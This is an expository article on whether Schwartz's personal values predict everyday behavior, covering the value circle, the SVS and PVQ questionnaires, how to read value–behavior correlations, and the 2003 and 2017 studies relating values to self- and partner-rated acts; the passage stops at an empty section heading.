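# Whether abstract personal values predict everyday behavior

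## What value surveys measure and what it means for them to predict behavior

Personal values are the broad goals that people consider important across situations, such as security, tradition or the welfare of those close to them. Most research on them since the early 1990s follows the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who also wrote the questionnaires that most researchers use. People who fill one in report what matters to them, but they may not live by it. Roccas and Sagiv (2017) acknowledge in *Values and Behavior* that researchers and laypeople alike often suspect such statements of being empty talk. Researchers have begun to give the same questionnaires to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which raises the same doubt about the models' answers.

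People's values are linked to their behavior, but usually only modestly. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, describe the relations found in earlier studies as "usually weak to moderate". The strength of the link varies considerably by value. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in the article *Values and Behavior* (not the later book of the same title), found that tradition and stimulation values were closely related to the acts that express them, while benevolence, achievement, conformity and security values were only marginally related to theirs. Interpreting these findings requires knowing what the questionnaires measure, what researchers count as behavior, and how much a "moderate" correlation lets anyone predict.

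### Schwartz's values

*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance, and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. This definition includes security and independence but excludes thirst and a preference for blue ties.

An attitude, by contrast, is a judgment of a particular thing, such as a policy or a party, and people can reach opposite attitudes from the same value. Politicians, for example, have invoked equality both for and against affirmative action. A norm is a group's expectation about how its members should act, and people may follow it regardless of their own values. A personality trait is a description of how someone tends to think, feel and behave. Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, use creativity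 to explain how traits differ from values. A person can value creativity without ever acting on it, but nobody would call a person creative who never did anything creative. Traits therefore predict behavior partly by definition, because they already summarize it. Values have no guaranteed link to behavior, so researchers have to test for one.

Schwartz derived his list of values from three things every person and society must do: meet bodily needs, deal with other people, and keep groups going. Conformity, for example, comes from the second and third, because conversations and communities don't last long if people follow every impulse that might hurt others. He arrived at ten values, and he and his colleagues later subdivided several of them.

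| Value | Goal | Narrower values in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking for oneself and choosing one's own course | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Not divided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Not divided |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society | Not divided |
| Power | Control over people and resources, and social standing | Dominance; resources |
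| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and for society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Interpersonal; rules |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Not divided |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; tolerance; nature |

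Some of these values are easy to confuse. Benevolence covers only the people one deals with regularly, while universalism also covers strangers and the natural world. Schwartz notes in *Basic Human Values* that conformity and tradition both put the self second to what others expect. Conformity means deferring to parents, teachers and bosses, while tradition means deferring to the customs and ideas of a religion or culture, which change far more slowly.

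The second part of Schwartz's theory arranges the values in a ring, called the value circle. The order is self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), security, power, achievement, hedonism, and stimulation, which sits next to self-direction. Neighboring values are compatible because a single act can often serve both. Achievement sits beside power, for example, because a promotion may bring both success and authority. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when pursuing one's own success leaves no time to help a friend.

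Two oppositions summarize the ring. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz reports evidence for this arrangement from 67 countries. People in those countries disagreed a great deal about which values matter most, but the same values tended to go together and the same ones tended to conflict.

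Most acts affect several values. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but it conflicts to some extent with hedonism, self-direction and stimulation, so whether people go should depend on the balance among all of these. If that is right, a behavior's correlations with values should fall steadily in both directions around the circle, from the value that favors it most to the value that favors it least. Roccas and Sagiv's book reports that among 1,892 Israeli students, the more religious gave more weight to conformity, security and especially tradition, and less to hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Benevolence had almost no relation to religiosity in this sample, although most earlier studies had found a small positive one, so the pattern is less consistent for some values than for others.

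Neighboring values blend into each other like colors, so the number of segments is a matter of convenience. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same circle into 19. Besides the subdivisions in the table, they added face, the wish to protect one's public image, between power and security, and humility, the recognition of one's own insignificance, between conservation and self-transcendence. They tested the scheme on 6,059 people in ten countries and could distinguish all 19 values. They also describe a study of immigration attitudes in Italy, Spain and Germany that shows how a finer division can help. People who valued societal security were much more likely to think that immigration does harm, while concern for personal security made no difference. A single security score would have hidden this difference. Researchers who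 don't need such detail can merge the 19 back into the ten, and much of the research on behavior uses the ten.

### The questionnaires, and why researchers center the scores

The older instrument is the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS). It lists 56 or 57 values, each with a short explanation, and people rate how important each one is as a guiding principle in their lives. One item, for universalism, is "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) and 3 (important) to 7 (of supreme importance). It deliberately has more positive points than negative ones because people rate nearly all values as at least somewhat important. Even power, which ranks last in most societies, averages about 2.4.

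Rating abstractions is hard, especially for people with little schooling, so Schwartz later wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read about another person and rate how much that person is like them, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". A universalism portrait begins, "She thinks it is important that every person in the world be treated equally." The items never use the word "value". Schwartz simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. The PVQ has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. The European Social Survey, a large recurring poll, uses the 21-item version, and the 57-item version covers all 19 values.

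The two instruments agree only moderately. When Israeli students completed both, their scores for the same value correlated at .67 for security, .60 for power and .44 for conformity. These figures are a useful comparison when a correlation between a value and a behavior looks low, because even two measures of the same value correlate well below 1.

Both instruments also mix what a person cares about with how they use the scale, because some people rate everything highly and others give few high ratings. Researchers usually correct for this by centering, which means subtracting a person's average rating of all values from each of that person's ratings. As a simple example, suppose Anna and Boris rate only four values from 1 to 6.

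| | Security | Benevolence | Self-direction | Power | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, as rated | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Anna, centered | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Boris, as rated | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Boris, centered | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Anna and Boris both rated security 5, which is Boris's highest rating and tied for Anna's lowest. Anna rated benevolence two points higher than Boris did, but their centered scores are equal because each rated it half a point above their own average.

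Schwartz's argument for the correction follows from the circle. If people act on trade-offs between values, then a value's priority should predict behavior better than general enthusiasm does. He more often gets the same effect by holding each person's average constant in the statistical analysis. The drawback of centered scores is that they always sum to zero, so nobody can be high on everything. If Anna does care more than Boris about all four values, the centered scores cannot show it.

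### What researchers count as behavior

Most studies rely on frequency reports, in which people estimate how often they have done certain things. Researchers choose these acts in advance because each seems to serve one value above all, and call them value-expressive behaviors. The best-known list, the Everyday Behavior Questionnaire (EBQ), has people rate 85 acts over the past year. The method is cheap and covers a wide range of behavior, and an average over several acts is more stable than any one of them. Its weakness is that the same person reports both the values and the behavior being correlated. Someone who likes to think of herself as kind may exaggerate both her concern for friends and how many favors she does them.

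According to Schwartz, research in Finland and Israel found that people with a stronger urge to present themselves well did not rate values as more important, which partly answers the concern that such people inflate their ratings. Measuring values and behavior at different times also helps, because a passing mood is then unlikely to explain a link between them. Roccas and Sagiv's book describes two separate studies, one in Italy and one in Israel, in which people filled in a value questionnaire a month or two before a national election and reported their vote a month or two after it. In both countries, those who gave priority to conservation values tended to vote for the right. The votes were still self-reported, however.

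Researchers who distrust self-reports can ask someone who knows a participant, such as a partner or friend, how often that person does these things. The reports of values and behavior then come from different people, but this adds new error, since a spouse does not see what happens at the office and may be biased for or against the participant. The remaining option is to observe people's choices directly, for instance when they divide money in an experiment or decide whether to volunteer. This leaves no doubt about what the person did, but a single choice is weak evidence of how someone usually behaves, and it depends on much besides values.

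That last problem affects all three methods to some degree, because Schwartz's questionnaires leave out context by design. They measure what matters to a person in general, and *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) acknowledges that priorities in a particular situation may vary around the general ones. A man who puts security first in life may be thinking only of pleasure while he orders dessert, and psychologists would call that momentary priority his value state.

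### What a correlation lets one predict

Once researchers have a value score and a behavior score for each person, they compute the correlation between the two, written *r*. They express each score as a distance from the group's average, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores typically spread around the average). They then multiply each person's two distances and average the products. The result lies between −1 and +1. It is positive when people above average on the value also tend to be above average on the behavior, negative when they tend to be below average on it, and zero when there is neither tendency.

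Squaring *r* gives the variance explained, the share of the differences between people in the behavior that goes along with differences in the value. By that measure most findings in this field look tiny. There is another way to put the same number, which many readers will find easier to judge. Take someone who is above the median on the value, that is, in the upper half of the group. How likely is it that this person is also in the upper half on the behavior? If the two scores jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to two measures), the chance is

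0.5 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the arcsine in radians.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Chance of being in the upper half on the behavior, given the upper half on the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| .15 | 2% | 55% |
| .34 | 12% | 61% |
| .50 | 25% | 67% |

If 1,000 people rated how much they value tradition and reported how often they keep holiday customs, and the correlation was .34, about 305 of the 500 who value tradition more would keep the customs more often than the median person, and 195 would not. The numbers would be reversed for the other 500. Using the ratings to predict who is above the median would therefore be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is too inaccurate for deciding whether to hire or convict someone, but a difference of 305 to 195 is easy to see when comparing large groups.

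Predictions are also more reliable for people with extreme scores. At the same correlation of .34, a person who scores two standard deviations above average on tradition (roughly the top 2 percent) has about a 77 percent chance of being in the upper half for following the customs.

Measurement error explains part of the shortfall. Random error in either score lowers the observed correlation. On average, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Schwartz gives an average reliability of only .57 for the 21-item PVQ, which is unsurprising because it measures most values with two items. If the true correlation is .50 and the behavior measure has a reliability of .80, a researcher would expect to observe a correlation of about .34 with the 21-item version and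 .39 with the 57-item version, which has a reliability of .77.

A correlation between a value score and a behavior doesn't show that the value caused the behavior, even when the value was measured first. In a chapter of Roccas and Sagiv's book, Ronald Fischer proposes that behavior is at least as likely to influence values as values are to influence behavior. In this literature, "predict" therefore often means only that one score helps to guess the other.

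A low correlation also does not prove that a value has no effect on behavior. The correlation measures whether differences in people's values go with differences in their behavior, so it tends to be low when people hardly differ. If everyone in an office helped colleagues equally often, helping could not correlate with benevolence, even if they all helped out of benevolence.

### Agreement across people and agreement within a profile

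Research on values also uses a second kind of correlation, called a profile correlation. The value–behavior correlation compares many people on one value, to test whether, for example, those who care more about benevolence help more. A profile correlation compares many values within one person, group or model, to test whether the values rated highest are also the ones expressed most in behavior. The two correlations can differ widely, as in the following example of four imaginary people. For each of three values, each person has a score from 1 to 6 for how important the value is to them and a score from 1 to 5 for how often they perform acts that express it.

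| | Benevolence: value / acts | Self-direction: value / acts | Power: value / acts | Profile correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 6 / 5 | 3.5 / 3 | 2.5 / 1 | .97 |
| David | 6 / 4 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 2.5 / 1.5 | .84 |
| Elena | 5.5 / 5 | 4.5 / 3 | 2 / 1 | .97 |
| Farid | 5.5 / 4 | 4.5 / 3.5 | 2 / 1.5 | .996 |

Within each row, the person's ratings and behavior agree almost perfectly, with benevolence first and power last in both. But the ratings don't predict how the four people differ from each other. Clara and David both rate benevolence at 6, yet one scores 5 on helpful acts and the other 4. Elena and Farid both rate it at 5.5, and their scores on helpful acts are also 5 and 4. The correlation across people is exactly zero, so the ratings can't be used to work out which of the four is the most helpful. The correlations for the other two values are also zero.

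Real people resemble each other in the way the example describes. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values (2012)*, which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports that individuals differ substantially in their priorities but that the average ranking of values is similar in most societies, with benevolence regularly near the top and power near the bottom. If most people also do small kindnesses more often than they order others about, then nearly anyone's values will match nearly anyone's acts, just as Clara's ratings match Farid's conduct about as well as David's ratings match his own.

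The reverse can happen too. Many people rate universalism highly, but few acts that express it are as easy as telling a colleague what to do. If everyone in a group goes to demonstrations less often than they give instructions, the profile correlation may be low or negative, even though those who care most about universalism go to the most demonstrations. A value–behavior correlation would show this pattern because it compares people with one another, regardless of how common the act is overall.

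A high correlation between a person's value profile and their behavior profile has to be compared with a baseline before it counts as evidence about that person in particular. The natural test is to pair the person's stated values with the behavior of someone picked at random and see how much the correlation drops.

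## The 2003 study that compared all ten values

Most early research on values examined only a few at a time. Schwartz cites research relating obedience to social class and equality to civil rights. According to *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), Bardi and Schwartz were the first to relate a comprehensive set of values to a wide range of behaviors. In three studies, they examined whether all ten values relate to common, recurrent behavior, which do so most strongly, and whether the relations form an overall pattern.

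### Why earlier studies could not rank the values

How well a value predicts behavior depends on which behavior researchers pick. Schwartz reports two surveys that show how much difference this makes. In one, 2,849 adults from the Rome region completed the PVQ and reported which coalition they had voted for in the 2001 Italian election. The other measured the values and political activism of 1,244 people in France. The table lists the values in their order around the circle. The Italian figures control for gender, age, income and education.

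| Value | Correlation with voting center-right (Italy) | Correlation with political activism (France) |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | −.28 | .28 |
| Benevolence | −.18 | .10 |
| Tradition | .07 | −.16 |
| Conformity | .10 | −.19 |
| Security | .20 | −.31 |
| Power | .14 | −.14 |
| Achievement | .08 | −.07 |
| Hedonism | .01 | .11 |
| Stimulation | −.03 | .21 |
| Self-direction | −.08 | .17 |

Stimulation had the third-strongest correlation with behavior of the ten values in France, but little or no correlation in Italy. Security was one of the two strongest predictors in both countries, but one of the weakest in Bardi and Schwartz's study, which used everyday acts instead.

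Collecting results from many separate studies would not have solved the problem, because the studies also differed in method. Some used a single act and others a set of acts, and a set usually gives a higher correlation because the accidents that affect each act partly cancel out. If *k* acts each correlate *r* with a value and *s* with one another, their average (after putting them on the same scale) correlates with the value at

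*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*s*).

If six acts each correlated .25 with a value and .30 with one another, their combined score would correlate .39 with the value. A value that one researcher tested with six acts would therefore look like a better predictor than a value another researcher tested with one, even if the individual acts correlated equally strongly with their values. A fair ranking of the values needs the same people, the same value questionnaire and a set of acts for every value.

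### How Bardi and Schwartz did it

Bardi and Schwartz adapted the act frequency approach from personality psychology, in which researchers judge how strongly people have a trait by how often they do things typical of it. For each of the ten values, they chose a set of behaviors that express it. Participants rated how often they performed these behaviors and also completed the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS).

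The study used everyday acts to represent the values, such as observing traditions and holidays for tradition, and keeping promises and lending things to neighbors for benevolence. Young and West (2010) note in *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?* that some of the acts could harm health. People who valued achievement more tended to take on too many commitments, and those who valued hedonism more tended to overeat. They describe the participants as a convenience sample of undergraduates, meaning students who were easy to recruit rather than chosen to represent a wider population.

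Even acts chosen in this way can serve several values. A student may lend a neighbor a bicycle out of kindness, because refusing would be rude, or because she hopes to borrow something later. The SVS counts politeness under conformity and returning favors under security, so the same loan could express three values. If people lend things for different reasons, lending will correlate less strongly with benevolence than an act whose only plausible motive is kindness.

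Bardi and Schwartz also had partners or peers, instead of the participants themselves, rate the participants' behavior. The participants still rated their own values.

### Which values predicted best

Stimulation and tradition related strongly to the behaviors that express them, four values related moderately, and the other four only marginally. *A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations* (Bardi, Calogero and Mullen, 2008) lists the Schwartz Value Survey items that measure each value, which help in interpreting this ranking.

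| Relation to its own behaviors | Value | What the SVS items name |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation | Daring, a varied life, an exciting life |
| Strong | Tradition | Respect for tradition, being devout, humble and moderate, accepting one's portion in life |
| Moderate | Hedonism | Pleasure, enjoying life, self-indulgence |
| Moderate | Power | Social power, authority, wealth |
| Moderate | Universalism | Equality, social justice, peace, nature, beauty, wisdom, broad-mindedness |
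| Moderate | Self-direction | Creativity, freedom, independence, curiosity, choosing one's own goals |
| Marginal | Security | Safety of family and nation, social order, cleanliness, returning favors |
| Marginal | Conformity | Politeness, obedience, self-discipline, honoring parents and elders |
| Marginal | Achievement | Being successful, capable, ambitious and influential |
| Marginal | Benevolence | Being helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible |

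Young and West report the highest correlations, above .62, for tradition and for hedonism and stimulation taken together, although Bardi and Schwartz place hedonism a step below stimulation. A correlation of .62 means that the value accounts for 38 percent of the variance in the behavior. Someone in the upper half of the group on tradition would have about a 71 percent chance of being in the upper half for traditional acts.

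That is very high for a field in which relations between values and behavior are usually weak to moderate, according to Lee and colleagues, who include both Bardi and Schwartz. It is also about as high as the agreement between the SVS and the PVQ when they measure the same value.

The correlations were lower when other people rated the behavior. Young and West say the associations "remained strong" with partner or peer ratings, while Ronald Fischer, in his chapter of Roccas and Sagiv's book, stresses that observers' ratings correlated consistently more weakly with values than self-ratings did. He takes this as a sign that self-reports may inflate the relation between values and behavior.

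But observers miss some acts, such as studying late at night before exams, which Fischer mentions as a typical item, so correlations would drop somewhat even if self-reports were not inflated. Suppose self-reports of behavior have a reliability of .80 and partners' ratings have a reliability of .50. A correlation of .62 with self-reports would then fall to .49 with partners' ratings because the partners' ratings contain more random error. We can't tell how much of a drop reflects inflation without knowing how reliable the observers are.

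Observers can also make the correlation too high. Fischer points out that people tend to spend time with others who share their values. Suppose a woman and her boyfriend both care about tradition, and he assumes that she keeps customs as often as he does. His rating of her behavior will then match her values even if he has paid little attention to what she does. Across many such couples, one partner's values would correlate with the other's ratings even if the ratings were inaccurate.

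### Why some values came out ahead

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms partly explain the ranking, because people may do what others expect of them whatever their own values. The items that make up each value score may also matter. The three stimulation items describe similar lives, so an act that suits one probably suits the others. The security items range from national defense to personal cleanliness, and someone who cares about cleanliness may have no particular interest in defense. An average of such different concerns is unlikely to predict any one set of acts well.

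This can't be the whole explanation, though. Tradition scores also combine rather different things, including humility, moderation and religious devotion, yet tradition was one of the two best predictors. Achievement was among the worst, although its items are much more alike.

Students may also differ more on some acts than on others, and the acts on which they differ more can correlate more strongly with values. A university may have devout students who keep every holiday and secular students who keep none, while almost everyone keeps most of their promises. The ranking could change in a different population, even if values affected people in the same way.

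The order within the groups is uncertain because the samples were small. In a sample of 150 people, an observed correlation of .40 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about .26 to .53, which includes values most psychologists would call weak and values they would call strong. With 1,000 people, the interval would shrink to between .35 and .45. The contrast between tradition and benevolence is therefore easier to trust than, for example, a difference between power and self-direction.

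### The circle of behaviors

Bardi and Schwartz's other main finding was a similar structure in the relations among all ten values, among the behaviors, and among values and behaviors combined. Acts that express neighboring values therefore tend to go together, while acts that express opposite values tend not to. People who often observe traditions, for example, should also be more likely than average to follow rules and less likely to seek out excitement.

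Researchers usually look for such a structure with multidimensional scaling. A computer program uses the correlation between every pair of scores to place each score as a point on a flat map. Scores with high correlations end up close together, and those with low or negative correlations end up far apart. The program doesn't use the value circle as input, so if the points for the ten sets of acts form a ring in roughly the expected order, that is evidence that the conflicts in Schwartz's theory affect what people do as well as what they say they care about.

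The surveys from Italy and France show how a single behavior can fit the pattern. Correlations with voting for the center-right rise at every step from universalism to security, then fall at every step through power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation to self-direction, which is next to universalism on the circle. The correlations with activism follow the reverse pattern, with one small exception at self-direction. Schwartz considers such exceptions useful because they may reveal special conditions that strengthen or weaken a particular value's effect.

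Other researchers have also found this pattern. Yang and colleagues gave the later 19-value questionnaire to 532 members of ethnic minorities in southwest China. For 13 of the 19 values, the strongest correlation was with acts that express that value or a neighboring one.

### Were the high correlations built into the questions?

Bardi and Schwartz chose the acts because they seemed to express particular values. This made sense for comparing values, since a value should at least predict the behavior that suits it best. But it means their results are weak evidence of how well values predict acts chosen for other reasons, and the correlations are closer to an upper limit than to an average for everyday life.

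Young and West's own research looked at other acts. They asked 2,196 fifteen-year-olds in the Glasgow area about their values and about smoking, drinking and drugs, and surveyed 1,256 of them again at 18 or 19. At 15, pupils who scored one standard deviation higher on opposition to authority were 17 to 67 percent more likely to smoke daily, drink on most days or use drugs weekly. But after Young and West adjusted for the pupils' backgrounds and their substance use at 15, only two of the eight value scores still predicted later use, and only marginally. This was a demanding test, because it left out any effect that values had already had by age 15. The study is only a rough comparison, because its questions about values and social attitudes did not come from Schwartz's questionnaires.

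A more serious objection is that some of the acts nearly repeat the value items. Someone who rates "respect for tradition" as very important and then reports that she observes traditional holidays has arguably answered the same question twice. The strong correlation for tradition might then show only that people answer consistently.

The ratings by partners and peers count against this version of the objection. If a participant merely repeated herself, her roommate would have no reason to report that she keeps the holidays. The ranking also counts against it, because benevolence had one of the weakest relations to its behaviors, even though "helpful" is a benevolence item and lending things to neighbors is an obvious way to be helpful. Overlap in wording may raise some correlations, but it doesn't reliably produce high ones.

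The item about respect for tradition is also unlikely to have produced the result alone. Suppose the five tradition items correlate .30 with one another, and the other four are related to keeping customs only through their connection with that one. For the whole score to correlate .62 with the behavior, that single item would have to correlate .93 with it, which is hardly possible with ordinary questionnaires. However, the item about being devout also overlaps with some traditional acts, especially religious ones, and two such items could account for more of the correlation than one.

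The similar structure of values and behaviors is weaker evidence than it may seem. If every set of acts just repeated the questionnaire items for its value, the acts would form the same circle as the values. The Italian voting figures are more persuasive because a vote for the center-right does not restate security or any of the other nine values. Its correlations still follow the order of the circle, although they are much lower than .62.

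Another version of the objection is that the correlation is real but uninteresting, because people who respect customs can be expected to keep them. But under Schwartz's distinction between values and traits, people can value a goal without acting on it, so a link between valuing and acting is a finding, even if it looks obvious afterwards. A more informative test would remove the overlapping items and check whether humility, moderation and accepting one's portion in life also predict how often people keep the holidays.

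Bardi and colleagues later studied values and behavior without questionnaires. They chose three words for each value, counted how often American newspapers used them from 1900 to 2000, and compared the counts with records of what people had done. In years when newspapers used "power", "strength" and "control" more often, for example, a larger share of the population was in the armed forces. Military records do not depend on anyone's memory or wish to look good. But the study compared years rather than people, and newspapers probably write more about strength during a war, when the armed forces grow because the government drafts men regardless of their values.

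## The four-country study with ratings by partners

In 2012, Schwartz and his colleagues divided the value circle into 19 values and showed that these narrower values had distinct links to attitudes. Nobody had yet related all 19 to behavior. The working paper *Relations of the New Circle of 19 Values to Behaviors* (2013) calls such a test critical for the theory, because the newly separated values would be of little use if they didn't help predict what people do.

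In the first test, conducted in Russia in 2012, 266 people reported their values and how often they had performed each of 85 everyday acts in the past year (Schwartz and Butenko, 2014, *Values and behavior: Validating the refined value theory in Russia*). Of the 19 values, 18 correlated more strongly with the set of acts chosen to express them than with any other set. If values and acts were unrelated, we'd expect this for about one value in 19. Every value also correlated negatively with acts that express opposing values.

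The Russian study relied on self-reports alone. For a larger study, *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior*, Schwartz, Cieciuch, Vecchione and colleagues (2017) recruited pairs of acquaintances in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States. Participants described their values on the 57-item PVQ and rated their own behavior on the Everyday Behavior Questionnaire (EBQ). Their partners also rated the participants' behavior, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

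The article's abstract gives a sample of 1,857 people, while the samples in its country table add up to 2,016. The discrepancy hardly affects precision, since the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of .34 runs from about .30 to .38 with either number. This study was large enough to distinguish a value that correlates .30 with the acts that express it from one that correlates .45, whereas Bardi and Schwartz's samples were too small to do so.

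### What the EBQ asks

The EBQ has 19 sets of three to six acts, one set for each value. People rate how often they did each act, relative to how often they had the opportunity, from "never" to "always", with a separate answer if they never had one. A plain count would be misleading for many acts. For example, someone whose friends and relatives stayed healthy all year can't have looked after a sick one, however much she cares about them.

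Several items include a condition that rules out the most obvious competing motive. The achievement acts include studying or working late before a deadline "even though I was already well prepared". Without that condition, the item would mainly identify people who had left things too late, because most students work late when they're behind, whatever they think of success. For conformity to rules, people report how often they pay the full fare when they could get away with not paying. Fear of being caught is then a poor explanation, although someone might pay out of fairness instead of respect for rules.

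Other acts have less to do with a single value. One personal security item is checking the expiration date on food. A person may do that to avoid illness, but also from habit or because the milk smelled odd last week.

### How far the partners agreed

Self-ratings and partner ratings of behavior correlated .43 on average, and between .29 and .61 for particular sets of acts. That is enough agreement to show that the ratings reflect something both people can see, but it leaves plenty of room for error. If the two ratings are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of their average is

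2*a* / (1 + *a*),

where *a* is the agreement between them. An agreement of .43 gives a reliability of .60, and the range from .29 to .61 gives reliabilities between .45 and .76. The least visible sets of acts therefore had much less chance of correlating strongly with anything.

Averaging self-ratings and partner ratings also does not make the behavior score independent of the person who reported the values, since half of it still comes from that person. Suppose the combined score correlates .34 with a value, and the two ratings correlate .43 with each other. Self-ratings and partner ratings might each correlate .29 with the value, which would be reassuring. But the same combined correlation could also occur if self-ratings correlated .40 with the value and partner ratings only .17, which would suggest that people describe their values and behavior more consistently than they act.

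### The correlations for each value

In his chapter of Roccas and Sagiv's book, Schwartz gives average correlations across the four countries between each value and the acts that express it. He also correlates those acts with the values on the opposite side of the circle, taken as a group. The table lists the results from strongest to weakest for every value except the two forms of benevolence, which are covered below.

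| Value | Correlation with its own acts | Opposing group | Correlation of the opposing group with those acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power: resources | .49 | Self-transcendence | −.38 |
| Stimulation | .48 | Conservation | −.50 |
| Hedonism | .44 | Conservation | −.46 |
| Power: dominance | .43 | Self-transcendence | −.34 |
| Tradition | .42 | Openness to change | −.27 |
| Universalism: nature | .40 | Self-enhancement | −.12 |
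| Self-direction: action | .37 | Conservation | −.43 |
| Self-direction: thought | .36 | Conservation | −.33 |
| Achievement | .36 | Self-transcendence | −.23 |
| Security: societal | .33 | Openness to change | −.18 |
| Face | .31 | Self-transcendence | −.32 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | .29 | Openness to change | −.13 |
| Universalism: tolerance | .28 | Self-enhancement | −.26 |
| Conformity: rules | .26 | Openness to change | −.16 |
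| Universalism: concern | .25 | Self-enhancement | −.13 |
| Security: personal | .21 | Openness to change | −.13 |
| Humility | .19 | Stimulation, hedonism, achievement and dominance | −.11 |

In the 2017 article, the correlations between values and behavior are slightly lower at both ends of the range, from .18 for humility and .20 for personal security to .47 for stimulation and .48 for power over resources. The average over all 19 values is about .34. Someone in the upper half for valuing power over resources has a 66 percent chance of being in the upper half for the acts that express it. For humility the chance is 56 percent, not much better than the 50 percent expected if the value and the acts were unrelated.

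Random error in the scores lowers the observed correlation. With reliabilities of .60 for behavior and .77 for values, an observed correlation of .34 would correspond to about .50 between error-free scores. This correction can't be exact, because partners disagree partly for reasons that aren't random.

For stimulation, hedonism and self-direction of action, the opposing group was more strongly related to the acts than the value itself was. For example, how much someone cared about safety, rules and customs predicted whether she looked for excitement slightly better than how much she cared about excitement did. This may be partly because the score for the whole conservation group draws on several times as many questionnaire items as the score for stimulation, so it contains less random error. But the result also fits Schwartz's claim that an act depends on what a person gives up by doing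 it.

### The trade-off model

If that claim is right, a prediction should improve when it includes the values that an act would harm. Schwartz and colleagues tested this with a regression, a method that finds the weighted combination of several scores that best predicts another score. They began with the frequency of a set of acts and chose two predictors, the value that should promote the acts and the opposing group that should inhibit them. With every score expressed in standard deviations from the average, the model is

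predicted behavior = *b*₁ × value + *b*₂ × opposing group.

If the theory is correct, *b*₁ should be positive and *b*₂ negative. Each coefficient describes how behavior differs between people who differ on one predictor but are equal on the other. A negative *b*₂ therefore means that the opposing group adds information beyond the value score.

The model works best for hedonism, which covers acts such as buying oneself things one doesn't need. The coefficients were .28 for hedonism and −.37 for conservation. Suppose two people, Gina and Hugo, are both one standard deviation above average on hedonism, but Gina is one standard deviation below average on conservation and Hugo is one above. The model predicts that Gina will be .28 + .37 = .65 standard deviations above average in hedonistic acts. For Hugo, it predicts .28 − .37 = −.09, slightly below average, although he values pleasure as much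 as she does. If scores follow a normal distribution, Gina has about a 78 percent chance of indulging herself more often than the median person, and Hugo has about a 46 percent chance.

The gain in accuracy is large. Hedonism alone, with a correlation of .44, explains 19 percent of the variance in these acts, while the two predictors together explain 29 percent. The second figure is the sum of each predictor's coefficient multiplied by its correlation with the acts (.28 × .44 + .37 × .46). Schwartz reports 29.4 percent.

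The model explained the least variance in personal security acts, at 4.3 percent. The coefficients were .15 for personal security and −.02 for openness to change, and Schwartz reports that personal security significantly predicted these acts in only two of the four countries. He suggests that inborn temperament or the situation may matter more for such acts than for others. The choice of acts could also explain the weak result, since cautious and careless people may both check the date on a yogurt.

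The model explained an average of 16 percent of the variance across all 19 values. But the figures for some of the weaker values are hard to reconcile with their correlations. Schwartz reports 11.2 percent for humility, although two predictors that correlate .19 and −.11 with an outcome would normally explain no more than about 5 percent together. The researchers fitted a multilevel model to all four countries together, and its estimate of explained variance may include more than the average relation within a country, so the correlation is probably the better guide for humility.

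All the opposing groups correlated negatively with the acts they should inhibit, but only nine of the 19 added significantly to the prediction. Both findings can hold because people who rate one side of the circle high tend to rate the other side low, and centering the scores strengthens this tendency. For example, self-transcendence correlated −.23 with achievement acts, but its coefficient was only −.04 once the model included achievement values. People who cared a lot about others worked late less often, mostly because they also cared less about success.

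Seven of the nine effects involved conservation or self-transcendence values. Conservation values inhibited all four kinds of acts that express openness, including hedonistic ones. Self-transcendence values inhibited acts of dominance, acts that display or secure wealth, and acts concerned with face. The other two effects were smaller. Self-enhancement values inhibited tolerance (−.13), and openness values inhibited societal security acts (−.07). A coefficient of −.07 is statistically significant in a study of this size but has hardly any practical importance.

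Schwartz concludes that concern for how one's behavior affects others restrains people from serving themselves or upsetting the existing order, whereas concern for oneself does not restrain people from helping others or keeping things stable. This is plausible, but the asymmetry might come from which acts the study asked about. The power items include manipulating others and mentioning how valuable one's possessions are, which many people find objectionable. The universalism items include collecting food or clothes for needy families, which an ambitious person has no strong reason to avoid and may even do to impress people. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study helpful acts that require the helper to give up power or status, such as turning down a promotion so that a colleague can have it.

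### What changed since 2003

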